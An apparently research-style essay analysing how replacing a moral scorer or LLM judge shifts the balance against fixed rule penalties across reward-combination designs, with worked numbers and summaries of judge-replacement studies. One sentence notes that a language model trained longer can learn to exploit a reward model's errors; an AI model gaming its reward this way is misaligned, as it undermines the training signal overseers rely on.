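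Suppose a team notices that the assistant reveals more confidences after a swap with α = 1.8, and raises the confidentiality penalty from 3 to 5.4. This restores that penalty's old strength, but the deception penalty, still set at 9, is equivalent to only 5 points on the old scale. The fix also reduces the deception penalty from three times the confidentiality penalty to only 1.67 times.

The following table lists the changes for a positive w and for rules with fixed penalties.

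| Change in the scorer | Condition under which it matters | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Wider spread (α above 1) | Any choice between scored options where the penalty stays fixed | Violations become cheaper |
| Narrower spread (α below 1) | The same | Violations become more expensive |
| Higher mean (β above 0) | Two scored options, one score each | No effect |
| Higher mean | An unscored default with a fixed total | Violations become cheaper |
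| Higher mean | Summed step scores and plans of different lengths | The longer plan gains, whether or not it breaks a rule |
| Higher mean | A minimum moral score for considering a violation | More violations qualify |
| More extreme probabilities | A separate probability for each option | Cheaper when both options lie in the middle range, more expensive near 0 or 1 |
| More extreme probabilities | One probability split between two options | Violations become cheaper |
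| More noise | One option of each kind, close to break-even | Errors both ways, with more violations if most cases lie below break-even |
| More noise | Many rule-breaking candidates with independent errors and few rule-keeping ones | Violations become cheaper |

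## Which ways of combining the signals pass the change on

Developers combine a moral score with rule penalties in several ways, and replacing the scorer can weaken the rules in one system and leave them unaffected in another. Suppose a new scorer multiplies every old score by 1.8 and adds 1, so α = 1.8 and β = 1. In the confidentiality case, disclosure then scores 8.56 instead of 4.2, and keeping the confidence scores 4.96 instead of 2.2.

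| Design | Effect of the wider spread | Effect of the higher mean |
|---|---|---|
| Moral score minus fixed penalties | The price of a violation falls from 3 old points to 1.67 | None between two scored options |
| A cut-off on the score that triggers a penalty | Different cases cross the cut-off | Different cases cross the cut-off |
| Sigmoid of the score minus a reference answer's score | Differences near the reference count for more, and distant ones for less | None, if the new scorer also scores the reference |
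| Whole total divided by one standard deviation | The price falls to 1.67 | None |
| Each term divided by its own standard deviation | None | None |
| Penalty adjusted to hold a set violation rate | None once the penalty has settled | None between two scored options |

The last three designs operate while a developer trains the agent, so they affect its later decisions only through what it has learned.

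### Adding the score and the penalties directly

A raw sum passes on the whole change in spread. OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards are a sum of this kind. Mu and colleagues define the total reward for an answer c to a prompt p as

R_tot(p, c) = R_rm(p, c) + Σᵢ wᵢ·φᵢ(p, c)

Here R_rm is the reward model's score, each φᵢ is a rule-based feature, such as the probability that the answer is judgmental, and wᵢ is that feature's weight. A feature with a negative weight acts as a rule penalty.

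To fit the weights, the team used about 6,700 prompts and had a language model write four answers of known quality to each. For a request that the system should refuse, these were one perfect refusal, two refusals with faults such as judgmental language, and one answer containing the forbidden material. For every pair in which answer a should rank above answer b, the loss is

max(0, 1 + R_tot(b) − R_tot(a))

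The fit changes only the rule weights, not the reward model. It takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough to reach a low error rate.

Suppose the reward model prefers a judgmental refusal to a perfect one by 2 points. The rule terms must then favour the perfect refusal by 3 points for it to win by the required margin of 1. After the swap, the reward model's preference grows to 3.6 points, and the judgmental refusal wins by 0.6. Refitting would raise the rule terms' contribution to 4.6 points, so the perfect refusal would again win by 1. But the reward model's scores have grown by a factor of 1.8 while the required margin has stayed at 1, so 4.6 new points are equivalent to only 2.56 old ones, down from 3. Refitting can therefore restore every ranking in the fitting data and still penalise violations less than before, relative to the reward model's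 scores.

The paper does not make clear whether the team refitted the weights for each reward model. It lists the reward model to be used in training as an input to the fit, which suggests they did. The team also added the rule terms to two other reward models, one trained with human safety labels and one with outdated safety data. This reduced unnecessary refusals by 16 and 10 percentage points respectively, but the paper does not state which weights these runs used. The results therefore cannot show that one set of weights works with several reward models.

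A separate experiment comes closer to measuring the effect of a change in scale. Mu and colleagues set the rule weights by hand, from +1 for an ideal answer to −1 for one with forbidden content, and then trained a second system with every weight multiplied by 10. This shifts the trade-off as much as dividing the reward model's scores by 10 would. The share of refusals in the ideal style rose from 2.9% with the original weights to 67.5% with the larger ones.

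The effects on safety were much smaller. For some rows, the column headings in the paper's results table conflict with its text. If the text is right, the share of answers free of unsafe content rose from 96.2% to 98.6%, and the share of legitimate requests not refused fell from 90.3% to 87.7%. The fall could be due to chance, since each of its two figures has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

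Refusal style was probably so sensitive because the reward model didn't encourage it. A system trained on the helpfulness reward model alone never produced an ideal refusal, but it already avoided unsafe content most of the time. This suggests that a swap matters most for rules that the learned scorer tends to oppose or ignore.

Another variant dropped the reward model's score on safety-related prompts and used only the rule terms. It refused legitimate requests slightly more often than the full method. A new reward model could not change the trade-off on those prompts because its score was not used, but replacing the language model that estimates the features still could.

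### Cut-offs on the learned score

Some designs use the learned score only to decide whether a fixed penalty applies. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, tested this in 25 text adventure games whose source code they had annotated for immoral actions such as theft and killing. Their agent estimates a value Q(a) for each action, based on the points it expects to earn in the game. A classifier trained on everyday moral judgements gives the action an immorality score f(a), and the agent then uses

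Q′(a) = Q(a) − 10 if f(a) > τ, and Q′(a) = Q(a) otherwise

The penalty of 10 is large enough to work almost as a ban. With it, the agent's immorality score per episode (the sum of severity grades from 1 to 3) fell from 3.13 to 1.90. Its progress through the games hardly changed, at 3.64% with the penalty and 3.68% without it. When the games' own annotations replaced the classifier, immorality fell to 0.13, so most of the remaining harm came from the classifier's errors.

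Here a swap changes which actions receive the penalty but not its size. The classifier's threshold was τ = 0.39. Because its scores are probabilities, the swap has to act on their log-odds. If the new classifier multiplies the log-odds of immorality by 1.8 and adds 1, it gives a score of 0.39 to an action that the old one scored at 0.31. Actions with old scores between 0.31 and 0.39 now receive the full penalty. If the new classifier subtracts 1 instead, which makes it more lenient, it gives a score of 0.39 to an action that the old one scored at 0.58. Actions with old scores between 0.39 and 0.58 then no longer receive the penalty.

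Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a second scorer, which estimates how pleasant a situation is and has no fixed range. The agent treated an action as immoral if this score fell below −1.92. Under the swap, the condition becomes

1.8·u + 1 < −1.92, or u < −1.62

where u is the old score. The agent therefore penalises more actions, even though the new scorer adds 1 to everything. Stretching the scale pushes low scores further down than the offset lifts them. The two effects balance at an old score of −1.25, so for thresholds above that point the same swap would reduce the number of penalised actions.

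The two thresholds differ because Hendrycks and colleagues set each one to a 10% false-positive rate, so that it flagged 10% of the harmless actions the agent's language model proposed along human walkthroughs of the games. Setting a threshold this way cancels the effect of any change in the scorer that keeps the cases in the same order, including a change in mean or spread. It does not make two scorers equally good at catching immoral actions. The everyday-morality classifier ranked a random immoral action above a random harmless one 72.5% of the time, compared with 59.4% for the pleasantness scorer.

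The same experiments included a version without a threshold, which subtracted 10 times the immorality score from every action's value. It did worse on both immorality (2.42) and progress (3.08%), which Hendrycks and colleagues attribute to noise in the classifier. For an action that the old classifier scored at 0.35, switching to the harsher new classifier raises the penalty from 3.5 to 4.7 without a threshold, but from 0 to 10 with one. With a threshold, small changes in the scorer therefore leave most penalties unchanged, but they can add or remove the entire penalty for actions that score near it.

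In some systems, a cut-off determines which model supplies the reward. Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models (2023) with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and an answer whose safety score fell below a cut-off received its reward from the safety model. Suppose the cut-off is a probability of 0.20 and the safety model's log-odds change as in the same swap. The wider spread alone would make the cut-off equivalent to an old score of 0.32, and the higher mean alone would lower it to 0.08. Together they bring it to 0.21, so nearly the same answers fall below it. A team that saw few answers move from one side of the cut-off to the other could wrongly conclude that the new scorer has the same scale as the old one.

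Answers that cross the cut-off get their reward from a different model, which uses a different scale. The jump in reward at the cut-off therefore depends on the scales of both models, and replacing the helpfulness model alone can change it.

### Bounded scores with a reference answer

Developers can limit the influence of extreme scores by passing them through the logistic function σ, also called a sigmoid, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. They can also subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, such as the answer an earlier version of the system gave. The score in the total is then

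s(a) = σ(m(a) − m(reference))

Any offset, even one that differs from prompt to prompt, appears in both scores and cancels. The change in spread remains, because the swap multiplies the difference inside the sigmoid by 1.8. For example, the confidentiality case could have a reference answer that scores 3.0 on the old scale and a penalty of 0.5 to suit the smaller range.

| Scorer | Reference score | Disclose | Keep the confidence | Gap | Decision |
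|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 3.0 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.46 | Keep |
| New | 6.4, from the new scorer | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.71 | Disclose |
| New | 3.0, saved from the old scorer | 0.996 | 0.88 | 0.12 | Keep |

The last row shows what can happen if a team computes its reference scores once and stores them. The offset no longer cancels, so both options score far above the reference, where the sigmoid is nearly flat. The gap shrinks to 0.12, so even a much smaller penalty would prevent disclosure. The assistant makes the same choice as with the old scorer, but only because the two options' scores are now so close.

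Unlike a raw sum, the sigmoid keeps the scores of any two options within 1 of each other, so no scorer can outweigh a penalty of 1 or more. A designer can therefore ban one action outright with a penalty above 1 and discourage another without ruling it out by setting its penalty below 1. Only the second penalty's effect will then depend on the scorer's scale.

### Normalising the total during training

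Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers and computes a total reward for each one. It then subtracts the group's mean from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation. This gives each answer's *advantage*, which determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely.

Dividing the total by its standard deviation might seem to solve the problem of scale, but it changes both parts of the total by the same factor. If answer b breaks a rule and answer c does not, their advantages differ by

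[w·(m(b) − m(c)) − λ]/S

where S is the standard deviation of the group's totals. Since S is positive, it cannot change which answer comes out ahead. The moral gain needed to offset a violation is still λ/w, and after the swap this is worth 1.67 old points.

The moral score also makes up a larger share of the training signal. Suppose one of eight answers breaks the rule, the penalty is 3, and the moral scores are uncorrelated with violations and have a standard deviation of 2 before the swap. The swap then raises the moral score's share of the variance in the totals from 80% to 93%.

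Several teams have found this imbalance with other kinds of reward. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains models to turn written music into programs, warns that high-variance rewards can dominate the total even when the other rewards have substantial weights. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, rewarded a model both for agreement between its answers and for its confidence. When they added the two rewards before normalising, the confidence reward dominated the training updates by roughly a factor of ten, and accuracy fell.

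Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *LightningRL* with rewards for accuracy and speed. The accuracy reward was either −1 or 1, and it often outweighed the finer differences in speed, so many answers received nearly the same advantage.

### Normalising each term separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose dividing each reward by its own standard deviation within the group before adding them up. With one moral score and one rule, the advantage becomes

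A(a) = w·[m(a) − μₘ]/σₘ − λ·[v(a) − μᵥ]/σᵥ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each term over the answers to one prompt. The swap multiplies both m(a) − μₘ and σₘ by 1.8, and subtracting the mean removes its offset, so every advantage stays the same. The method then normalises the combined advantages again over the whole training batch, which does not affect the balance between the terms.

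Dividing each signal by its standard deviation within the group removes the dependence on the scorer's scale, but the effective penalty for a violation then depends on the other answers in the group. If one of eight answers breaks the rule, the violation indicator v has a standard deviation of 0.33, so the effective penalty is λ/0.33, or about 3.0 units when λ = 1. If four of eight break it, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the penalty is 2.0 units. When w = 1, each unit is one standard deviation of the group's moral scores, so the penalty in moral points also depends on how much those scores vary.

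| Answers that break the rule | Standard deviation of v | Price in units | Price if σₘ = 2 | Price if σₘ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 4.0 points | 1.0 point |
| 2 of 8 | 0.43 | 2.3 | 4.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 1 of 8 | 0.33 | 3.0 | 6.0 points | 1.5 points |
| 1 of 16 | 0.24 | 4.1 | 8.3 points | 2.1 points |

These figures use the standard deviation formula from *C-MORAL* (2026), a method for designing molecules with language models. The formula divides by the number of answers. Liu and colleagues divide by one fewer in their worked examples, which gives 2.83 and 1.87 units instead of 3.0 and 2.0. The moral term shrinks by the same factor, so each penalty is still worth the same number of moral points.

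As the agent learns the rule and violations become rarer, the effective penalty for each remaining violation rises. Sampling 16 answers instead of 8 also raises the effective penalty when only one answer breaks the rule, although an engineer might choose the group size purely for efficiency.

The last two columns show a more serious problem for a moral scorer. When little is at stake, the moral scores in a group lie close together, so σₘ is small and a small gain in moral score is enough to offset a violation. When the stakes are high, σₘ is large and offsetting the same violation takes a much larger gain. If a designer chose a fixed penalty so that the agent would break the rule only for a large moral gain, separate normalisation weakens this protection in trivial cases and strengthens it in emergencies.

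The formula also determines whether training favours rule-breaking answers on average. Let r be the correlation between moral score and rule-breaking within the group. The average advantage of the rule-breaking answers exceeds that of the others by

(w·r − λ)/σᵥ

A correlation cannot exceed 1, so if λ is at least as large as w, rule-breaking answers never have a net advantage on average, however much good they do. If λ is smaller than w, the outcome depends on how consistently rule-breaking answers score higher, not on how much higher they score. A disclosure that saves a life and one that spares someone minor embarrassment could produce the same correlation and be encouraged equally.

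The result also depends on which terms a team normalises together. Joarder and colleagues add a small reward for correct formatting to their answer-agreement reward and normalise the sum. The balance between rewards combined this way still depends on their original scales. Similarly, a team that normalised several rule penalties together would keep the ratios between them. If it normalised each penalty separately, breaking the rule that the agent broke least often would be penalised more heavily relative to breaking the others.

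Separate normalisation has nevertheless performed well when a model must satisfy several requirements at once. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools correctly and in a required format. Compared with GRPO, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. When they kept the raw sum and removed the division by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format. These tasks rarely require breaking one requirement to satisfy another, so the results do not show how well the method handles a justified violation.

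#### Normalising with running averages

A team can also normalise the moral score with statistics updated gradually during training. This makes the trade-off between the moral score and the rule penalties less dependent on any single group of answers, but the statistics take time to adjust after the scorer is replaced. With a decay of 0.99 per batch, each update keeps 99% of the previous estimate and takes 1% from the new batch. After 100 batches, the statistics from before the replacement still have a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

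Suppose the old normalised scores had a standard deviation of 1, the penalty is 3, and the system keeps a running average of the standard deviation. Replacing the scorer then temporarily weakens the penalty relative to the moral scores.

| Batches since the swap | Weight of the old statistics | Price in old points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.67 |
| 50 | 61% | 2.19 |
| 100 | 37% | 2.51 |
| 200 | 13% | 2.82 |
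| 300 | 5% | 2.93 |

During this period, training rewards some violations that it would have discouraged before and will discourage again later. A short run could end before the correction is complete. Resetting the statistics at the swap avoids the delay.

### Adjusting the penalty to hold a violation rate

In the designs so far, the developer fixes λ and the violation rate follows from it. An alternative is to fix the rate and let the penalty adjust. A simple version updates the penalty after each batch:

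λ ← λ + η·(measured violation rate − target rate)

where η is the step size. If the agent breaks the rule too often, λ rises, and if violations are rarer than the target, it falls. Mathematicians call such an adjustable penalty a *Lagrange multiplier*. Safe RLHF, a training method that Dai and colleagues published in 2023, uses one to balance helpfulness against a limit on harm.

This design can gradually compensate for a change in the moral scorer's spread. If the penalty settled at 3 with the old scorer, it will settle at 5.4 with the new one, which is equivalent to 3 points on the old scale. In the earlier example where the moral-score gaps had a standard deviation of 2, the same change in spread raised the violation rate from 6.7% to 20%. With the old rate as the target and a step size of 1, the penalty needs about 40 updates to rise from 3 to 5, even if the agent responds to each change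 immediately.

The multiplier also offsets changes that a designer might want to keep. If the new scorer correctly recognises more emergencies in which disclosure is justified, violations rise and the multiplier raises the penalty until violations return to the old rate. The same happens if users bring more emergencies to the agent. A stable violation rate therefore does not mean that the agent breaks the rule in the right cases. A new scorer could lead it to disclose confidences in trivial disputes and keep them in emergencies without changing the rate.

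Replacing the model that measures violations, by contrast, can change the true violation rate, because the multiplier is adjusted using that model's measurements. Suppose the target is 6%, and a new detector misses one violation in three. The multiplier will settle where the detector reports 6%, so the reported rate will not reveal that the true rate is 9%.

In Safe RLHF, a learned *cost model* scores how harmful an answer is, and the method limits the average cost. If a new cost model multiplies all costs by 1.8 and adds 1, a limit of d on the new scale is equivalent to

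(d − 1)/1.8

on the old one. With a limit of 0, the wider spread alone would make no difference, since the multiplier would shrink to compensate. The offset would tighten the limit to −0.56 on the old scale, and the agent would become more cautious than anyone intended. An offset of −1 would loosen the limit to +0.56. This is the reverse of what happens when a moral scorer changes in a raw sum, where the spread matters and the offset cancels.

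The multiplier also stops adjusting when training ends. If a team uses its final value as a fixed penalty when choosing between actions, replacing the scorer later shifts the trade-off between the moral score and the penalty, as it would in any other raw sum.

### Effects at decision time and through training

When a system uses the total to choose between actions, a scorer swap takes effect with the next decision, and reinstalling the old scorer reverses it. If the total is instead used as a training reward, the swap has no effect until the developer next trains the agent. The agent then learns the new trade-off and keeps it even if the team reinstalls the old scorer.

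Training also tends to change the probability of a decision and not simply flip it. In the usual set-up, a further penalty discourages the agent from moving far from its starting behaviour. If the strength of this penalty is b, the ideal result of training gives each action a probability proportional to

(starting probability)·exp(U(a)/b)

Suppose the agent starts out equally likely to disclose the confidence or keep it, and b = 1. With the old totals of 1.2 for disclosing and 2.2 for keeping, it would disclose 27% of the time. With the new totals of 5.56 and 4.96, it would disclose 65% of the time. The wider spread of scores makes the fixed penalties count for less. It also weakens the pull towards the starting behaviour, because b is also fixed and did not grow with the scores.

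Real training often falls short of this ideal. Hendrycks and colleagues tried lowering the reward the agent learned from when it acted immorally, instead of lowering the action's value directly. When they used the games' own annotations to identify immoral actions, this reduced immorality only to 1.26, compared with 0.13 for the direct method. The reward penalty was 0.5 and the direct penalty was 10, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. But it shows that an agent can keep breaking a rule after being penalised for it in training.

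Changing the weights may also have less effect than the formula suggests. Liu and colleagues trained a mathematics model with one reward for correct answers and another for keeping within a length limit. They reduced the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5. On AIME, a set of difficult competition problems, the share of answers over the limit stayed within 1.3 percentage points of its original level. It clearly rose only when the weight was reduced to 0.25.

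In a raw sum, increasing the scorer's spread by a factor of 1.8 changes the balance as much as cutting the weight on the other signal to 0.56 of its original value. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that replacing the scorer with one of this wider spread would have had little effect on the length of answers. They explain that the length limit was much easier to learn than mathematics, so the model satisfied it first regardless of the weight. Compliance with a rule that regularly blocks the morally better action would probably change more, because the agent could not satisfy both the rule and the scorer.

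When Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers, reducing its weight steadily increased the number of long answers. A rule could be given priority over a moral score in the same way, by counting the score only when an action breaks no rule and giving violations a total of 0. A high moral score could then never offset a violation. However, the 0 would stay fixed when the scorer was replaced, so the swap could still change which action wins. A rule-keeping action with an old score of −0.3 would lose to a violation, but the swap would raise its score to 0.46 and it would win.

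A swap can also change how quickly the agent learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves a lower bound on the time that training needs to raise the expected reward by a given amount. If V is the average variance of the scores over answers that the agent is likely to give at the start, this time is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3)

When the scores of those answers are close, training has little to distinguish them by, so it is slow even if the scores rank every answer correctly. Multiplying all scores by 1.8 multiplies V by 3.24 and lowers the lower bound on training time by about a third, but this does not guarantee faster training because the true time may be well above the bound. In a blended objective, the variance of the rule penalties also contributes to V.

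The paper tested the idea by training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several reward models, using a stronger reward model in place of human judgement. After one pass through the data, the increase in the stronger model's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the training reward model's scores and −0.28 with that model's accuracy on the language model's own answers. One reward model ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them similar scores, and the language model improved more slowly with it than with less accurate ones. With longer training, the advantage of an inaccurate reward model can disappear, because the language model learns to exploit its errors.

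These correlations come from only a few reward models. The experiments first put all the reward models on a common scale, so they show the effect of how well a scorer separates the agent's likely answers, but they do not test the effect of multiplying every score by a constant.

How much accuracy matters also depends on how the system uses the scores. The paper proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-N sampling, because that method depends only on the order of the answers. A blended objective also depends on the size of the gaps between their scores.

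The paper also proves that one reward model can be better than another for training one agent but worse for training a different agent, because the two agents start out likely to give different answers. So if a company retrains two assistants with the same new moral scorer and the same penalties, their willingness to break a rule could change by different amounts in the same training time.

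## What has been measured when scorers and judges are replaced

No study appears to have measured how replacing a moral scorer changes its trade-off against rule penalties. The closest evidence comes from reward models and from language models that judge research proposals, code and answers to questions. These experiments compare two or more scorers on the same material, but none includes a fixed penalty for breaking a rule. Any conclusion about how much moral score offsets a penalty is therefore an inference from the formula that combines the two.

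Most of the studies report average shifts, rankings or accuracy, which can all stay the same while the gaps between scores grow or shrink. Fewer measure the gaps themselves, which bear more directly on the trade-off against fixed rule penalties.

### Three judge replacements on the same proposals

Some automated research systems use a language model to score research proposals, and their developers replace this judge when a newer version comes out. Zhang and Yang (*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, 2026) tested three such replacements with openly available models: Qwen 3.5 to 3.6, Gemma 3 to 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2. The old and new judges scored the same proposals under the same instructions. Zhang and Yang registered their main tests and analysis code before collecting each stage's scores, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

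The material was 348 machine-learning proposals based on conference submissions that human reviewers had already rated. Of these, 48 formed an *anchor set*, a fixed set that every version of a scorer scores. Twelve anchors were sound, twelve were flawed and the other 24 were ordinary proposals. The remaining 300 proposals formed a pool. The pool comparisons below use 220 of them for Qwen and Gemma, and all 300 for Mistral.

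| Replacement | Shift on the anchor set | Shift on the pool | Separation of sound and flawed anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 to 3.92 |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 |

All figures are in standard deviations. Shifts are measured in standard deviations of the two versions' scores taken together. Separation is the difference between the average scores of sound and flawed anchors, measured in standard deviations within those groups.

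The Qwen result clearly contradicts the assumption, which developers often make, that a newer judge will be stricter. The direction of Gemma's shift on the pool is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 more lenient to 0.26 stricter.

Mistral's average shift is misleading because the new judge gave 93% of the pool the same score, so 86% of all pairs were tied. It still wrote reasons specific to each proposal. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it listed more for the flawed anchors than for the sound ones, so the failure came when it turned its assessment into a number.

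In a blended objective, any penalty above zero decides between two options with equal moral scores, so the agent would keep the rule in every tie. On the anchor set, the standard deviation of Mistral's scores fell from 0.94 to 0.31. If this had been a uniform change of scale, α would be 0.33, and offsetting a violation would take three times as many points on the old scale. A judge that became more lenient on average could therefore make an agent stricter about its rules.

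The collapse depended on the wording of the instructions and on the task. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning raised the standard deviation from 0.31 to 0.53, while changing the randomness of the model's output made little difference. When the judges reviewed 48 pieces of code instead, the new Mistral gave its most common score only 31% of the time. It was still much more lenient than its predecessor, averaging 6.83 against 5.04, but it separated correct from faulty code almost as well.

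### Changes in the gaps between scores

Zhang and Yang also divided the pool into thirds by the human reviewers' overall ratings. The table shows the average change in the judge's score for each third, in standard deviations. The last column is the change for the strongest third minus the change for the weakest.

| Replacement | Weakest third | Middle third | Strongest third | Change in the gap between strongest and weakest |
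|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +0.23 | +0.37 | +0.41 | +0.18 |
| Gemma | −0.80 | +0.20 | +0.43 | +1.23 |
| Mistral | +0.75 | +0.26 | +0.30 | −0.45 |

Gemma had the smallest average shift on the pool but by far the largest change in the gap between strong and weak proposals. If a rule-breaking option resembled the strong proposals and a rule-keeping option resembled the weak ones, this replacement would add 1.23 standard deviations to the rule-breaking option's lead. Qwen's average shifted three times as far as Gemma's, but most of that shift would cancel when the two options are compared. Zhang and Yang give no confidence intervals for the thirds, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

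A uniform stretch of the old scores would not explain much of this. The changes in individual proposals' scores had a standard deviation of 1.14 points for Qwen and 1.33 for Gemma, and the best linear conversion from old scores to new reduced these figures only to 1.06 and 1.29. The new Gemma's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges, so its wider gaps seem to reflect better judgement, at least in part.

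If the scores of two options changed independently, the gap between them would vary by √2 times as much as each score, or by about 1.6 points for Qwen and 1.9 for Gemma. Some of this variation is random and occurs between calls to the same judge. When both Gemma versions scored the pool a second time, the changes for individual proposals correlated at 0.81 with those from the first round. For Qwen the correlation was only 0.25, so most of its changes for individual proposals would not recur.

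Zhang and Yang had another language model compare the reasons that the old and new judges gave for proposals whose score had moved by at least one point. This was meant to separate changes of scale from changes of judgement. The model found that the two judges had made the same assessment but given it a different number in 46% of these cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. No human checked the comparisons, but they suggest that many large changes in score came from a different reading of the proposal.

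Missing background knowledge explained little of the difference. When both versions received the same extracted facts about a proposal, the average difference between them narrowed by only 0.06 standard deviations. The versions also reacted differently to irrelevant criticism. When a sound proposal came with a list of another proposal's defects, the old Qwen scored it 0.95 points lower and the new one 0.30 points lower. Replacing a moral scorer that reads users' arguments could likewise make an agent easier or harder to persuade.

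### Turnover and the noise floor

If a system selects the top 30% of proposals, replacing the judge changes which ones it selects. In Zhang and Yang's main results, this turnover was 37% for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral. Some turnover would occur without replacement, because these judges can score the same proposal differently on different occasions. Zhang and Yang therefore had every judge score its pool again and compared each judge's two selections.

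| Family | Turnover when the old judge repeats | Turnover when the new judge repeats | Extra turnover from the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 24% | 29% | 12 points |
| Gemma | 24% | 11% | 35 points |
| Mistral | 38% | 2.7% | 14 points |

The last column is the turnover between versions minus the average of the two repeat rates. Adding that average back gives turnover between versions of about 38%, 52% and 34%, which conflicts with the main results for Gemma and Mistral. The paper does not explain the difference. For Mistral, part of it may come from how the analysis broke ties, since the new judge gave nearly every proposal the same score. That would also explain the judge's very low repeat rate. All three replacements changed the selection more than repeat scoring did, but the size of the effect is uncertain for Gemma and Mistral.

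Switching to another family of models was usually more disruptive. Across the twelve possible cross-family replacements among the six judges, turnover ranged from 40% to 77%, and average scores differed by up to 1.6 standard deviations. If a system accepted every proposal that scored at least 6, up to 59% of its decisions would change. A team that has to switch providers because its judge is no longer available could see a change this large.

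### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang describe these changes with a simple model of a judge. The judge assesses a proposal on several criteria, such as soundness, evidence and novelty, and z is the list of these assessments. Its score is

s = g(c·z + b)

where c contains the weight of each criterion, b is a constant, and g is an increasing function that converts the result into a score. Replacing the judge can change any of these three parts, and Zhang and Yang recommend a different response for each.

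| Class | What changes | Visible sign | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | The constant b | Scores move together and keep their order | Recalibrate on the anchor set |
| Order | The criterion weights c | Some pairs swap places | Rescore with the new judge, or keep the old one |
| Resolution | The function g becomes nearly flat | Most items get the same score | Do not deploy |

They classify Qwen as mainly a change of origin, Gemma as a change of order and Mistral as a loss of resolution.

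Their proposed audit uses about 200 calls on the anchor set, before the new judge scores anything important. The team checks for the three problems in a fixed order:

- Resolution has failed if more than half the scores have the same value, or if the separation between sound and flawed anchors is below 0.30.
- Order has changed if the two versions agree with each other less than each agrees with itself on repeat scoring. The measure of agreement is Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.
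- Origin has moved if more than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions change at the fixed cut-off of 6.

Zhang and Yang settled on these thresholds after seeing the results of the three replacements, so they tested them on two new pairs of hosted models. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchor set, and 12.5% of decisions changed. Separation remained high, so the audit recommended recalibration. On the pool of 220 proposals, the shift was larger, at 0.73 standard deviations, and 33% of decisions changed. Recalibrating on the anchors reduced that share to 19%. In the second pair, the larger DeepSeek model was more lenient than the smaller one by 0.42 standard deviations, and the audit again recommended recalibration. Zhang and Yang did not check this pair on the pool.

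The test was narrower than the audit because it applied only the thresholds for separation and changed decisions. On the anchor set, single scores from the two GPT versions had a τ of 0.85, while repeat scoring gave 0.89 for the old version and 0.92 for the new one. Under the published order check, this should have led to rescoring rather than recalibration. Qwen would also fail the check, with a τ of 0.61 between versions against 0.70 and 0.68 on repeat scoring. The check has no margin for sampling error, so it may be too sensitive to small changes in ranking.

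The most important omission for a blended objective is a separate class for a pure change of spread. Zhang and Yang prove that if all the criterion weights change by the same positive factor, an increasing function can convert every old score exactly into the new one. Such a change is therefore correctable in their model, but the audit can miss it. Suppose the new scorer multiplies every score's distance from the cut-off of 6 by 1.8. An action that scored 7 now scores 7.8, and one that scored 5 now scores 4.2. The ranking, the separation in standard deviations and every accept-or-reject decision stay the same, so the audit finds no problem. But the gap between the actions has grown from 2 points to 3.6, which is enough to outweigh a penalty of 3.

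The audit can also raise a false alarm about the exchange rate. Adding a constant to every score changes neither the exchange rate nor the choice between two scored options, but it may change many decisions made at a fixed cut-off.

### Accuracy after an upgrade

Developers more often compare an old and a new judge by accuracy, and newer or larger judges are not always more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) studied four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. The judges chose the better of two answers on three datasets. The researchers tested each change to the next larger or newer model on each dataset, for a total of 18 tests.

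After correction for the number of tests, only the step from Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter model to its 4-billion-parameter model reliably improved accuracy, and only on two of the three datasets. Accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, and rose less on human preferences collected by Chatbot Arena. On the third dataset, PandaLM, the smallest Qwen3 model scored 77.9% and the largest 76.9%. Consecutive MiniMax releases never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points.

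Two judges can be similarly accurate and still give different verdicts. Yang and colleagues used a statistical test that compares the number of cases only the old judge got right with the number only the new one got right. If both numbers are large and about equal, the test shows no difference in accuracy, even though many verdicts have changed.

Better judges were also less sensitive to irrelevant features of an answer. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts but only 14.7% of the latest MiniMax model's. Bias towards answers padded with empty text fell from 54.7% to about 13%. If a moral scorer improved in the same way, an agent would gain less from defending a violation at length, which would justifiably raise the effective penalty for such violations.

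Asking the same judge repeatedly did little to correct its errors. A majority vote over five calls raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy on LLMBar only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the model tended to make the same mistake each time. Repeat scoring therefore measures how much one judge's answers vary, but it doesn't show which errors a replacement might remove or introduce.

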